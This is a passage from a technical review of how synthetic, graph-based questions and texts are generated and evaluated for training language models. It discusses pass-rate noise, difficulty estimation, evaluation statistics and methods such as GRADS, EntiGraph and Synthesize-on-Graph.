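For RL, errors in the measured pass rate matter less in the middle of the range than near the ends. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much a model can learn from a question in one step, and this limit is highest at a pass rate of 50%. The variance of the rewards, p × (1 − p), is also highest at 50%, but at 37.5% it is 94% of that maximum, so mistaking one rate for the other makes little difference. Mistaking 10% for 0% is worse, because a filter would discard a question from which the model could still learn.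 With eight attempts per question, this would happen to 43% of questions whose true pass rate is 10%.

*DRIFT* (2026) reduces the noise by combining each new measurement with earlier ones:

estimate = α × previous estimate + (1 − α) × new pass rate

If α is 0.5, a question with an earlier estimate of 20% and a new pass rate of 60% gets a new estimate of 40%. The estimate lags behind when the model is improving quickly.

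### One model, one budget, one moment

More attempts can make a pass rate more precise, but the rate still applies only to the model and conditions tested. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar et al., 2026) sorted mathematics problems into those that a model never, sometimes or always solved. Switching to another model moved 32.3% of the problems to a different group. Some of this was probably noise, since a problem near a boundary can change groups when the same model tries it again. Raising one model's length limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of problems it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, because many of them needed longer answers than the lower limit allowed.

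Lu and colleagues also collected about 78,000 problems from public RL datasets and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, try each one eight times. The model solved 12.2% of the problems on some tries but not others, never solved 6.3%, and always solved the rest. The problems it always or never solved, about 88% of the collection, gave no learning signal in that round. Training on the whole collection raised the model's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8 points.

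Pass rates also go out of date during training because the student improves. A question the student passes 40% of the time in the first week may be at 100% in the third. A pass rate from the teacher or from last year's student is therefore a weak guide to what the current student should practise. Pipelines can remeasure pass rates at intervals, which takes more attempts, or update an estimate as training proceeds, as *DARE* (2026) does.

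### GRADS: making depth predict difficulty

Designed difficulty would be more useful if it counted only the steps that a solver can't avoid. In *GRADS*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with questions about three collections of documents: software issues from GitHub, notes from a particle-physics experiment at CERN, and records of simulated cyberattacks.

GRADS builds an "evidence graph" for each question. Its nodes are claims rather than entities, and each claim points to its source. A link from one claim to another means that the second can't be established without the first. A language model checks each link with a deletion test. If a solver could still derive the second claim after the first was removed, the link doesn't count.

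In the invented graph, three claims form a chain: Novak's company is Lumen Labs, her company acquired Vireo, and the firm it acquired makes detectors. The second and third claims each depend on the one before, so the chain has two necessary links and a depth of 2. Adding the claim that Lumen Labs is based in Orlec makes the graph larger but not deeper, because reaching "detectors" doesn't require that claim.

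The procedure works in rounds:

1. A program selects a group of related records as a starting point.
2. A model searches for further evidence, and other models turn it into claims and links.
3. The deletion test removes unnecessary links from the count, and ordinary code computes the depth, which is the number of links in the longest necessary chain ending at the answer.
4. If the chain is too short, the search continues.
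5. Once it is long enough, a model selects the part of the graph with the required depth, and another writes a question from that part alone.
6. Further models check that the sources support the claims and that each step is needed.

Questions with a depth of up to 3 count as Easy, those with a depth of 4 or 5 as Medium, and those with a depth of 8 or more as Hard. The gap at 6 and 7 keeps Medium and Hard apart. A limit on how many separate branches can meet at the answer prevents a question from qualifying as Hard just by having more clues. Hard questions use about 40 model calls each, compared with 17.5 for Easy ones.

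Yang and colleagues compared GRADS with two earlier generators, TaskCraft and WebShaper, and with prompting a Claude Code agent for a question of the desired difficulty. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried 20 questions from each method in every band and domain. Its score is the weighted share of the expected claims that its answer contained. The table shows scores averaged across the three domains.

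| Method | Depth: Easy | Depth: Medium | Depth: Hard | Score: Easy | Score: Medium | Score: Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADS | 3.2 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 74% | 61% | 49% |
| TaskCraft | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| WebShaper | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Plain prompting | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 67% | 57% | 61% |

Only GRADS had scores that fell from Easy to Medium to Hard in every domain. Its 25-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since each average covers 60 questions and has a standard error of at most 6.5 points. Yang and colleagues also say that only GRADS's depth rises steadily with the requested band. But in their own figures, depth also rises steadily with plain prompting in all three domains, though it never reaches the level required for Hard.

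The depth comparison favours GRADS because Yang and colleagues measured the other methods on GRADS's own scale, which those methods were not designed for. The solver scores are better evidence of difficulty, and they show that depth misses much of what makes a question hard. Plain prompting's Medium questions were shallower than GRADS's but slightly harder for the solver.

Across 335 GRADS questions, the rank correlation with score was −0.45 for depth, −0.38 for the number of claims, and −0.17 for the number of branches meeting at the answer. Depth predicts scores best of the three, but it explains only about 20% to 30% of the variation within each domain, so Yang and colleagues recommend trusting the three bands more than the exact depth of any one question.

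The order of the bands also held for weaker solvers:

| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 61% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23% | 15% | 11% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the order of the difficulty bands depends on the data rather than the solver. How hard each band is clearly does depend on the solver, because the Easy questions were harder for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model than the Hard ones were for Opus. The bands can therefore help to rank questions, but someone choosing RL questions for a particular student model still needs to measure its pass rate.

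Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models, not people, decide which links are necessary, and that the same graph supplies a question's content and defines its difficulty. Opus 4.8 wrote the questions, judged the answers and was the main solver, although they report that the trend held with a different judge and a different graph builder. The deletion test checks whether a solver could derive a claim, but not whether it could guess it. Novak's university doesn't establish where her company is, so every link on the intended path could be classed as necessary even if a solver could guess Vesna.

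### Whether the GRADS data trains well

Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B with SFT on 55 to 65 worked examples per method and domain, each showing the searches and reasoning that led to an answer.

| Training data | Physics | GitHub | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| TaskCraft | 25.1% | 17.3% | 25.4% |
| WebShaper | 28.5% | 18.4% | 25.7% |
| Plain prompting | 30.1% | 15.9% | 29.7% |
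| GRADS | 33.9% | 28.4% | 44.5% |

The gains over the untrained model are large for so few examples, but much of what the model learned may have been how to finish with a properly formatted answer. Before training, it gave a final answer in the required format on only about 5% of questions, and in two domains it ran out of turns on more than two thirds of the questions. After training on GRADS data, it gave a properly formatted answer at least 95% of the time.

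The comparison with the other training sets has two weaknesses. GRADS also generated the test questions, so its training data matched the test most closely, and there was no external benchmark. Each figure also comes from whichever of three saved versions of the model scored best on the test itself. Yang and colleagues estimate the noise in later comparisons on this test at 4.3 points either way. The lead over plain prompting exceeds that on GitHub and security but not on physics, where it is 3.8 points.

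Training then continued with 30 steps of RL on 240 new questions per domain. The best scores rose by 0.2 to 2.3 points, all within the noise, so the experiment does not show that RL on these questions improves accuracy. The model did use up to 19.5% fewer tool calls.

### Predicting difficulty without any attempts

Measuring pass rates takes a lot of compute, because sixteen attempts at each of 80,000 questions would be 1.28 million in total. It takes less compute to measure difficulty on a small sample and train a statistical model to predict it for the rest from features of the graph and the text.

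*Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs* measured how hard questions are for people. About 38 people answered each of 156 questions generated from popular Wikipedia articles, and a question's difficulty was the share of people who got it wrong, which averaged 34%. The researchers also computed nine features for each question, including the number of hops, how many links the entities had, how readable the question was, and how close the distractors were to the right answer in the graph.

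The best model explained 52% of the variation in difficulty on held-out questions, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.64. The most useful feature was how close the distractors were in meaning to the question, relative to how close the correct answer was. Knowing whether a question had one hop or two did not improve the predictions, and removing that feature along with another raised the explained variation to 58%. The finding about hops is compatible with the GRADS result, which came from questions with a much wider range of depths and no answer options.

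These figures are uncertain because the held-out set had only about 31 questions, and the researchers chose the 58% version after trying several combinations of features on that same set. The difficulties they were predicting are also noisy, since a question with 38 answers and an error rate of 34% has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The model predicts what people find hard, which may differ from what a language model finds hard. For example, a person may struggle with an obscure name that appears thousands of times in a language model's training data.

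The question that scored as most difficult, with 97.5% wrong answers, had two valid answers, and people preferred the one marked wrong. Measuring difficulty exposed this flaw, which the earlier checks had missed.

### Measuring difficulty while writing

Most pipelines write their questions first and measure difficulty afterwards. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a pipeline for science questions that measures difficulty during writing. A model writes a batch of questions from related passages, and a smaller model tries to answer them without the passages. The first model is then shown which questions the smaller one solved, and it writes a harder batch. In early tests, just asking for hard questions had little effect. Identifying the solved questions worked better, as did asking whether an expert could answer from general knowledge alone.

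The smaller model answers each question once with its passages and once without. The team most values questions that the model can answer only with the passages, since the source supports the answers but general knowledge isn't enough. One attempt in each condition is very little evidence, though. If the model can answer a question half the time without the passages, it will fail a single attempt half the time, and the question could then wrongly appear to need them.

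For search questions, the team sets difficulty during construction and then measures it with models. A program follows links between Wikipedia articles to build questions that range from two hops with no obfuscated entities to six hops with four. A question passes only if a strong model fails all eight attempts to answer it from memory and an agent with a search tool succeeds at least once in eight attempts, but not too often in the first four. These tests catch many shortcuts that counting hops would miss, but some questions will pass by luck. A model that can recall the answer 10% of the time will still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

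A pass rate of zero can also mean that the stated answer is wrong. In a separate pipeline for science tasks, the K2 Team found that the leading cause of false zeros was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the program that checked answers, which made the program reject every correct answer. The team now trusts a zero only after substituting the expected answer back into the original problem. It also looks at the failed attempts, because a "wrong" answer that several of them share may be right. For a question from a knowledge graph, a similar check would compare each triple on the path with its source passage. If the graph reversed the acquisition, a student that correctly named Vireo as the company Lumen Labs acquired would be marked wrong every time, and the question would look very hard.

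## Testing whether the generated data helped

A student model may score higher after training on path questions for reasons unrelated to the graph, such as learning how to present an answer or copying a stronger teacher. A fair test needs a separate comparison for each alternative explanation.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

Suppose a student scores 40% before training and 52% after training on path questions. The other scores in the table are also invented.

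| Comparison | Rival explanation for the gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, given the same prompt as the trained one | The prompt helped, not the training | 42% |
| Training on the answer format alone | The student learned to finish and present its answers | 46% |
| Continued pretraining on the source documents | The facts would have helped in any form | 47% |
| Questions from the same teacher, written without a graph | Any questions from this teacher would have helped | 50% |
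| Human-written questions | Ordinary practice questions would have done as well | 51% |
| The teacher's own score | The student copied what the teacher could already do | 60% |

The prompt alone accounts for two of the 12 points, which leaves 10 as the benefit of training the student. Only two of those 10 points count in favor of building a graph, because the student reached 50% when trained on questions the same teacher wrote without one.

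Researchers can teach a student model the answer format alone by training it on an unrelated subject with answers in the same form. Comparing against this student matters most when the untrained model often gives no usable answer, as in the GRADS experiment. The student trained on raw documents needs the same format training, since plain text doesn't teach a model how to answer a test.

Every student should also be trained on the same number of examples for the same number of steps. Even then, the amount of text can differ. Ten thousand questions with 1,000-token traces contain 10 million tokens, while the same number of bare questions and answers might contain 500,000. Training also has to be long enough to have an effect, and it may have been too short in the contract study, where random and constrained chains tied.

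If the teacher scores 60% and the student 52%, the student's whole gain could come from copying the teacher. Copying can't fully explain a student score above the teacher's, but the student may just follow the test's conventions better.

### When one pipeline writes both sets of questions

Many studies generate their training and test questions with the same pipeline. For example, Dedhia and colleagues built ICD-Bench, a medical test set, from the same graph as their training questions. Such a test can show that the model learned what it was trained on, but not that the training helps on other tasks.

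Researchers usually remove any test path that also occurs in the training set, but different paths can share most of their facts. Suppose the training set contains these two paths from the invented graph:

- Ada Novak → Lumen Labs → Vireo → detectors
- Ada Novak → Tarn University → Orlec → Vesna

The full test path, Ada Novak → Lumen Labs → Orlec → Vesna, does not occur in training, but two of its three triples and its answer do.

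The overlap is larger in a realistic dataset. Suppose a graph has 10,000 triples, and 8,000 three-hop training questions draw on them uniformly at random. Each triple then occurs in 2.4 questions on average, and only about 9% occur in none. About 75% of new test questions (0.91³) will therefore rely entirely on facts that were in the training questions.

A stricter split removes every training question that shares a triple, an entity or a source document with the test set. The training and test questions still share the teacher's style, including its phrasing, typical answer length and the kinds of fact it tends to ask about. Although the contract study held out whole contracts, its student improved far more on the pipeline's own questions than on HotpotQA.

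A strict split between training and test documents also doesn't remove systematic errors. If the extraction model tends to reverse who acquired whom, it will do so in both sets, and the student will score higher for learning the same mistake. Only an external benchmark with independently checked answers can expose this.

### How many questions a test needs

A two-point advantage may be chance, even with every comparison in place. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of a score then has the same formula as the standard error of a pass rate, with questions in place of attempts. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, it is 2.2 points. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 500, it is 3.2 points, so a two-point gap is very weak evidence that one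 model is better.

The number of questions needed to detect a gain is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the gain and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size d (80% power). If the models answer different questions and each gets close to 50% right, V is about 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If they answer the same questions, V is about the share of questions that only one model gets right.

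| Design, with scores near 50% | V | Questions for a 2-point gain | Questions for a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 0.50 | 9,800 per model | 1,570 per model |
| Same questions, models differ on 25% | 0.25 | 4,900 | 780 |
| Same questions, models differ on 10% | 0.10 | 1,960 | 310 |

Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed to detect a gap between them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that it cut this number by a median factor of 2.15 on one public leaderboard. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the reported size with 80% power.

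The 10% row is optimistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is usually close to p × (1 − p), where p is a model's score. For scores near 50%, V is then about 0.25, and detecting a two-point gain would take about 4,900 questions.

Part of the disagreement comes from each model's own inconsistency. If the pass rates on a set of questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two runs of the same model will differ on a third of them. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest gain that a test of 198 questions can detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited answers would lower this only to about 6.6 points, because the choice of questions adds noise that repetition can't remove.

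These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but questions from one graph often share facts or documents. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. For a test made from a graph, researchers can group the questions by source document or shared triple when they calculate the standard error.

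Making many comparisons also risks false positives. A team that tries 20 useless variations of its pipeline should expect one to look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models. After correction for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

A large test measures one student precisely, but another student trained on the same data with a different random seed might score differently. Wang warns that over a small number of training steps, this variation can exceed the real effect. Researchers therefore need to train several students on each dataset before concluding that one dataset is better.

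### SynthWorlds: the same questions in a real and a renamed world

Even with good controls, a gain can come from either new facts or a better ability to combine facts. In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built a test that helps to separate the two. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and renamed the people, places and organisations, so that Geoffrey Hinton, for example, became Caleb Ardent. They kept the new names consistent, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, its university becomes the University of Metrovale. They also shifted all dates by 39 years.

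GPT-5-mini wrote a document about each renamed entity, and a model then restored the real names to make a matching document. To check whether the renaming hid the entities, Gu and colleagues told a model that the names were false, asked it to identify each entity, and removed every document where it succeeded. The final test has 1,200 questions of two to four hops, each in one version with real names and one with false names. The scores below are Token F1, from 0 to 100.

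| What the model could use | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, renamed | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 21.6 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| One search of the documents | 49.8 | 24.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| Searches alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 46.8 | 38.3 |
| The needed documents and some distractors | 88.1 | 90.1 | 75.4 | 80.3 |

The scores near zero show that memory is almost useless in the renamed world. Knowing the real world didn't help when the models received the needed documents, either. All four models in the full results scored 2 to 10 points higher on the renamed questions than on the real-world ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts interfere with reading.

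Faults in the real versions may also contribute. One printed example is a question about when a historian began living in "Arathon", which appears to be an invented name that the conversion failed to change back to the real one. A hand check of 30 question pairs found no faults, but 30 is too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

Memory helped most when the models had to search. With one search, the gap between GPT-5-mini's scores in the real world and the renamed one grew from 21.4 to 25.4 points. The search system, which also relied on GPT-5-mini, found 56% of the needed documents in the real world and 45% in the renamed one. A search agent's score on ordinary questions therefore partly reflects what it already knows.

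GPT-5-mini also wrote the questions, which may have raised its scores. This should affect the gap between the worlds less, because the model wrote the material for both.

Researchers could give a student model the real-world and renamed versions of the test before and after training it on path questions. A closed-book gain on only the real-world version would suggest that the student had learned new facts. An open-book gain on the renamed version would suggest that it had become better at reading or at combining facts, provided that a student trained only on the format did not gain as much. Gu and colleagues tested existing models, so their results don't show which of these gains graph-based training produces.

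### LoHoSearch: questions with many candidates

A different problem with tests for search agents is that models quickly outgrow them. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the best scores on BrowseComp, which uses human-written questions, rose from about 30% to over 90% in ten months. They argue that question writers tend to choose familiar entities and can't tell how many others fit a clue, whereas a graph makes it possible to count them.

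The graph has 7.62 million Wikipedia entities and 265 million hyperlinks. For a link from A to B, the "search space" is the number of entities of A's type that link to B. If Lumen Labs is one of 60 companies that link to Orlec, the clue "a company connected with Orlec" has a search space of 60.

About half the questions have a tree shape, in which three clues lead to the answer. Each clue must have a search space larger than three, any two clues together must leave more than one candidate, and all three must leave exactly one. Every clue is therefore necessary, at least within the graph. The other questions use denser groups of up to ten entities whose links can form cycles.

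A language model then writes vague descriptions of the links. For example, one question describes social work as a discipline with three historical methods, including individual casework, and identifies a record producer only as someone who studied it.

Several automatic filters follow, one of which removes questions that an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly answered correctly. Human reviewers then accepted 75.5% of the remaining questions as written and 22.3% after small wording changes, which left 544 questions. They confirmed a unique answer for only 70.8% of the questions. For the rest, they found no other answer but couldn't rule one out.

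GPT-5.5 had the highest score in the mid-2026 tests, at 34.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 followed with 15.5% to 16.0%. With 544 questions, the standard error at 16% is about 1.6 points, so GPT-5.5's lead is clear, but the next three are too close to rank. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also have affected the ranking, because questions that are hard for DeepSeek-V3.2 may not be equally hard for other model families.

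LoHoSearch questions require long searches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.8% on BrowseComp, averaging 35 tool calls in successful runs, and 10.0% on LoHoSearch, averaging 61. Within LoHoSearch, it scored 11.9% on the trees and 8.0% on the denser groups. Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to the denser groups' more complex structure, but the 3.9-point difference has a standard error of about 2.6, so it could easily be chance.

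LoHoSearch can distinguish strong agents, but it is less suitable for measuring how much a small student gained from training. By Wang's rule, a student scoring near 10% would have to improve by about 3.6 points for the gain to be reliably detectable with 544 questions. A much weaker student could improve at ordinary searches and still answer almost none of these questions.

### ChemComp: chemistry questions with expert feedback

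In a specialist field, experts also have to check that the questions make sense. Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues built the ChemComp benchmark from the introductions of chemistry papers (*Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). They used GPT-4o to extract a graph, sampled paths whose facts came from different passages, and had o3-mini combine the facts into questions. Chemists reviewed the output over several rounds, and the researchers changed the instructions in response. The share of questions the chemists accepted rose from 5% to 90%.

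The final set has 1,188 questions of one to four hops. In a sample of 120, chemists rated 69% perfect, 21% good and 10% poor. The poor ratings were mostly because the questions had several valid answers. The tested models averaged 34% without the source passages and 66% with them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking scored highest with the passages (73.3%), and GPT-5 scored highest without them (45.1%).

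Khodadad and colleagues conclude that combining facts remains difficult even with perfect retrieval, but their results suggest that this is only part of the problem. When given the source passages, the models averaged about 74% on one-hop questions, which don't require combining facts, and 60% on four-hop questions. Most of the four-hop failures could therefore have other causes, such as ambiguous questions or difficulty with the chemistry.

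Some of the four-hop questions also have shortcuts. One path runs from solutions to graphene, to membranes, to nitrogen, and to a porous material that absorbs oxygen much more readily than nitrogen. The question describes nitrogen as "the major atmospheric diatomic gas", so anyone who recognises it can ignore the graphene and the membranes.

The researchers also compared ChemComp with 980 chemistry questions from HotpotQA, on which the models averaged 49% from memory and 79% with the supporting text. Mistral Large scored 72.6% on ChemComp with the passages but only 1.1% on HotpotQA, probably because its answers didn't follow the required format. The other models scored higher on HotpotQA than on ChemComp. Without Mistral Large, the HotpotQA averages rise to 53% and 85%.

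Because o3-mini wrote the questions, Khodadad and colleagues warn that they may slightly favour it. Comparing its ranks on ChemComp and HotpotQA gives a rough check. Among the 13 models that took both tests, o3-mini ranked third on HotpotQA and second on ChemComp when answering from memory, and third and sixth when given the passages. These rankings show no consistent advantage, but a student model trained on thousands of o3-mini's questions would have far more opportunity to learn its habits.

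ChemComp also excludes every question that all the tested models got wrong. This removes many faulty questions, but it also removes valid ones that were too hard for those models. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether a new student model has learned to answer those harder questions.

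## Generated text compared with raw documents for teaching new facts

A model can be trained on the documents behind a graph instead of on questions from the graph. When the collection is small, this teaches the model little and can even lower its score. Training on text that presents the same facts in many new combinations works much better.

### Why rereading a small collection does not work

*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that a language model may need to see a fact stated in hundreds or thousands of ways to learn it. It also cites the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. For example, a model that has read "The founder of Lumen Labs is Ada Novak" may be unable to say which company Ada Novak founded.

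The web covers well-known subjects in many forms. Linear algebra, for example, appears in textbooks, lecture notes, forum discussions and computer code. A new field might have only a few textbooks, and training a model on them twenty times just repeats the same sentences.

Yang and colleagues tested this with 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. These texts total 1.3 million tokens, compared with 14.9 billion for the smallest corpus they list from earlier work on continued pretraining. They used 4,609 questions with four options each, and added the article's title and author to each question so that a model could answer from memory.

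The student, Llama 3 8B, scored 39.49% before any further training. It scored lower after continued pretraining on the articles, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes and the amount of ordinary web text mixed in. They suggest that the narrow range of text damaged the model's general ability, and that the articles state each fact in too few ways.

### EntiGraph

Their alternative, EntiGraph, has four steps:

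1. A teacher model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For a pair of entities, the teacher receives the document again and writes about how the two are related in it.
3. The teacher does the same for groups of three entities.
4. The student continues pretraining on all the resulting text, mixed with ordinary web text to limit forgetting.

An article that mentions Ada Novak, Lumen Labs, Vireo and Orlec has six pairs of entities and four groups of three, so it yields ten texts. An article with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. One of the first article's ten texts would be about Novak and Vireo, which the article may never mention together. To relate them, the teacher has to write that Novak's company bought Vireo, which puts a fact that previously took two hops in a single passage.

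EntiGraph uses a graph more loosely than the pipelines described so far. Its graph has no labelled relations, and it produces ordinary prose instead of questions with known answers.

EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher to expand the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many. For comparison, Yang and colleagues also had the teacher paraphrase the articles repeatedly, using three different prompts.

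| Text used for continued pretraining | Tokens | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.49% |
| Raw articles | 1.3 million | Below 39.49% |
| Paraphrases | Up to 38 million | Clearly below EntiGraph at the same size |
| EntiGraph text | 455 million | 56.22% |

Accuracy with EntiGraph grew log-linearly with the amount of text, so going from 200 to 400 million tokens added about as many points as going from 20 to 40 million. More text probably also meant more training steps, as in the contract study, but steps alone can't explain the result, because accuracy rose more slowly when the text was paraphrases instead. The researchers stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover larger amounts.

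EntiGraph's advantage more likely comes from bringing together facts that appear separately in the articles than from more varied wording. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral dissertation that extends the EntiGraph work, Yang (2026) measured the share of short token sequences in the generated text that also occurred in the source. For two-token sequences, the share was 23.4% for EntiGraph and 21.4% for paraphrases. For eight-token sequences, it was 0.24% and 0.51%. Both methods had thoroughly reworded the articles.

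The student could also use what it had learned outside multiple-choice tests. After further training to follow instructions, it summarised articles from memory, given only the title and author. When asked for longer summaries, it included more of the main points and only a few more false claims, whereas the student trained on raw articles mostly added false claims.

EntiGraph also helped with a much smaller collection of 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, totaling 124,000 tokens. Accuracy on the courses' exam questions rose from 48.26% to 53.87%.

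### How rearranged facts can keep helping

More EntiGraph text keeps raising the score, even though EntiGraph isn't meant to add facts that the documents lack. Yang and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model. In the model, the documents directly link some pairs of entities, and a student learns only the pairs that its training text links.

Each round of generation picks a starting entity and an end entity at random. If a chain of links connects them, the new text links the starting entity to every entity on the shortest chain. In the invented graph, picking Ada Novak and detectors would add links from Novak to both Vireo and detectors.

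Some pairs are therefore much easier to learn than others. Suppose there are V entities, and k of the possible end points would add a particular pair. The probability that the student has learned the pair after t rounds is

1 − (1 − k ÷ (V × (V − 1)))^t

With 100 entities and 1,000 rounds, this is about 99% if k is 50 but only about 10% if k is 1. The student learns the easy pairs early and the rest more and more slowly. Its score first rises in proportion to the amount of text, then log-linearly, and levels off once it has learned every pair that a chain connects. If this is right, the improvement seen up to 455 million tokens will eventually stop.

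A sum of many such terms closely fits the measured scores. This is fairly weak evidence, since such sums can fit many curves that rise and flatten. The simplified model also predicts that training on the raw articles will teach every link they state, but in the experiment that training lowered the score.

### When the documents are available

A company that wants a model to answer questions about its documents can usually give the model access to them, so Yang and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

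| Student | From memory | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | 56.22% | 62.60% |

Training on EntiGraph text gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave (16.73 points compared with 20.86), and retrieval didn't require 455 million tokens of generated text. Combining the two worked best, but training added only 2.25 points to retrieval alone. That gain is probably more than chance on 4,609 questions, although questions about the same article aren't independent.

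### Did the student just copy its teacher?

GPT-4 is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, but it scored only 51.30% from memory, about five points less than the trained student. The student must therefore have learned something from the articles that GPT-4 didn't already know.

This comparison doesn't completely rule out copying, because GPT-4 was given each article while writing. It answers 86.09% of the questions correctly when it has the article. The student could have benefited from GPT-4's better understanding of the articles, which a weaker teacher might not have provided.

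Yang tested this by using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the same size as the student, to write 334 million tokens of EntiGraph text. Accuracy grew at the same rate as with GPT-4's text but from a lower level. At 334 million tokens, the student still scored higher than GPT-4 did from memory. The small model's EntiGraph text also worked better than paraphrases written by the same model. A stronger teacher therefore helps, but the steady growth doesn't depend on one. Unlike the student, the small teacher had been trained to follow instructions, so the student may still have copied some of what it learned from the teacher.

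### Errors in the generated text

Any teacher model may invent facts. The researchers checked 150 random sentences from the GPT-4 text against the articles. They classed 53.2% as subjective, such as interpretations of a story, and found that the articles supported 94.4% of the rest. The sample had only about 70 factual sentences, so the true rate could be anywhere from 89% to 99%.

If the estimate is right, about 2.6% of all the sentences state a fact that the article doesn't support. The check didn't assess whether the subjective half was reasonable. Yang also warns that the teacher might invent more when writing about difficult material such as research papers.

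### Linking facts from different documents

EntiGraph works on one document at a time. If one article reports that Ada Novak founded Lumen Labs and another that Lumen Labs acquired Vireo, it won't generate a text about Novak and Vireo. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building a graph of the whole collection, linking entities that occur in the same paragraph.

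A program starts with an entity and one of its paragraphs, moves to neighbouring entities, and chooses the paragraphs closest in meaning to the starting one. It favours paths through entities it has used little so far. The teacher, GPT-4o mini, turns the chosen paragraphs into a connected narrative, followed by a question and a worked answer. The program randomly pairs entities that still have too little coverage, and the teacher compares the two entities in each pair.

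Jiang and colleagues tested the method on QuALITY and on MultiHop-RAG, whose questions require facts from several news articles. The student model was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and it answered from memory.

| Amount of generated text | MultiHop-RAG | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 37.4% |
| 1.5 times the collection | 70.9% | 44.0% |
| 4.5 times the collection | 74.1% | 46.2% |

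On MultiHop-RAG, Synthesize-on-Graph clearly beat EntiGraph, whose scores stopped improving or fell once the generated text exceeded 1.5 times the size of the collection. EntiGraph did slightly better on QuALITY, where each question concerns a single article. Jiang and colleagues therefore restricted Synthesize-on-Graph to paths within one article for that test, which removed its main advantage. As in the EntiGraph study, training on the raw documents made the student worse on both tests.

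The comparison covers only small amounts of text. EntiGraph's experiment used about 350 times as much text as the collection contained, and the log-linear trend means much of its gain came at sizes Jiang and colleagues didn't test. Their narratives also come with questions and answers, which EntiGraph's text lacks, so their student may have learned how to answer questions as well as the facts themselves. This matters on MultiHop-RAG, where an answer had to match the reference exactly and the prompt contained no examples. But practice with questions can't explain the whole gain. Training only on the comparisons between entities, which don't include questions, still raised the MultiHop-RAG score from 55.3% to 63.7%.

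Longer paths didn't help. With training data 4.5 times the size of the collection, the MultiHop-RAG score was 74.0% for one-hop paths, 71.9% for two-hop and 69.3% for three-hop. With 1,000 test questions, only the gap between one and three hops is clearly larger than chance would explain. With training data nine times the size of the collection, an equal mix of one- and two-hop paths scored 76.1%.

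Retrieval without training scored 73.5%, about the same as the trained student's 73.2% from memory. Combining retrieval with training gave only 70.7%, whereas the combination had helped with EntiGraph. The drop of nearly three points is about two standard errors, so it may be partly due to chance.

### Choosing facts the student doesn't know

Both methods try to cover all the documents, including facts that the student already knows. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGen*, first test the student on each fact in a graph extracted from the documents. The teacher writes several true versions of the fact and several false ones, and the student judges each with a yes or no. The measure of how poorly the student knows the fact is

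loss = −average of log(probability the student gives to the right answer)

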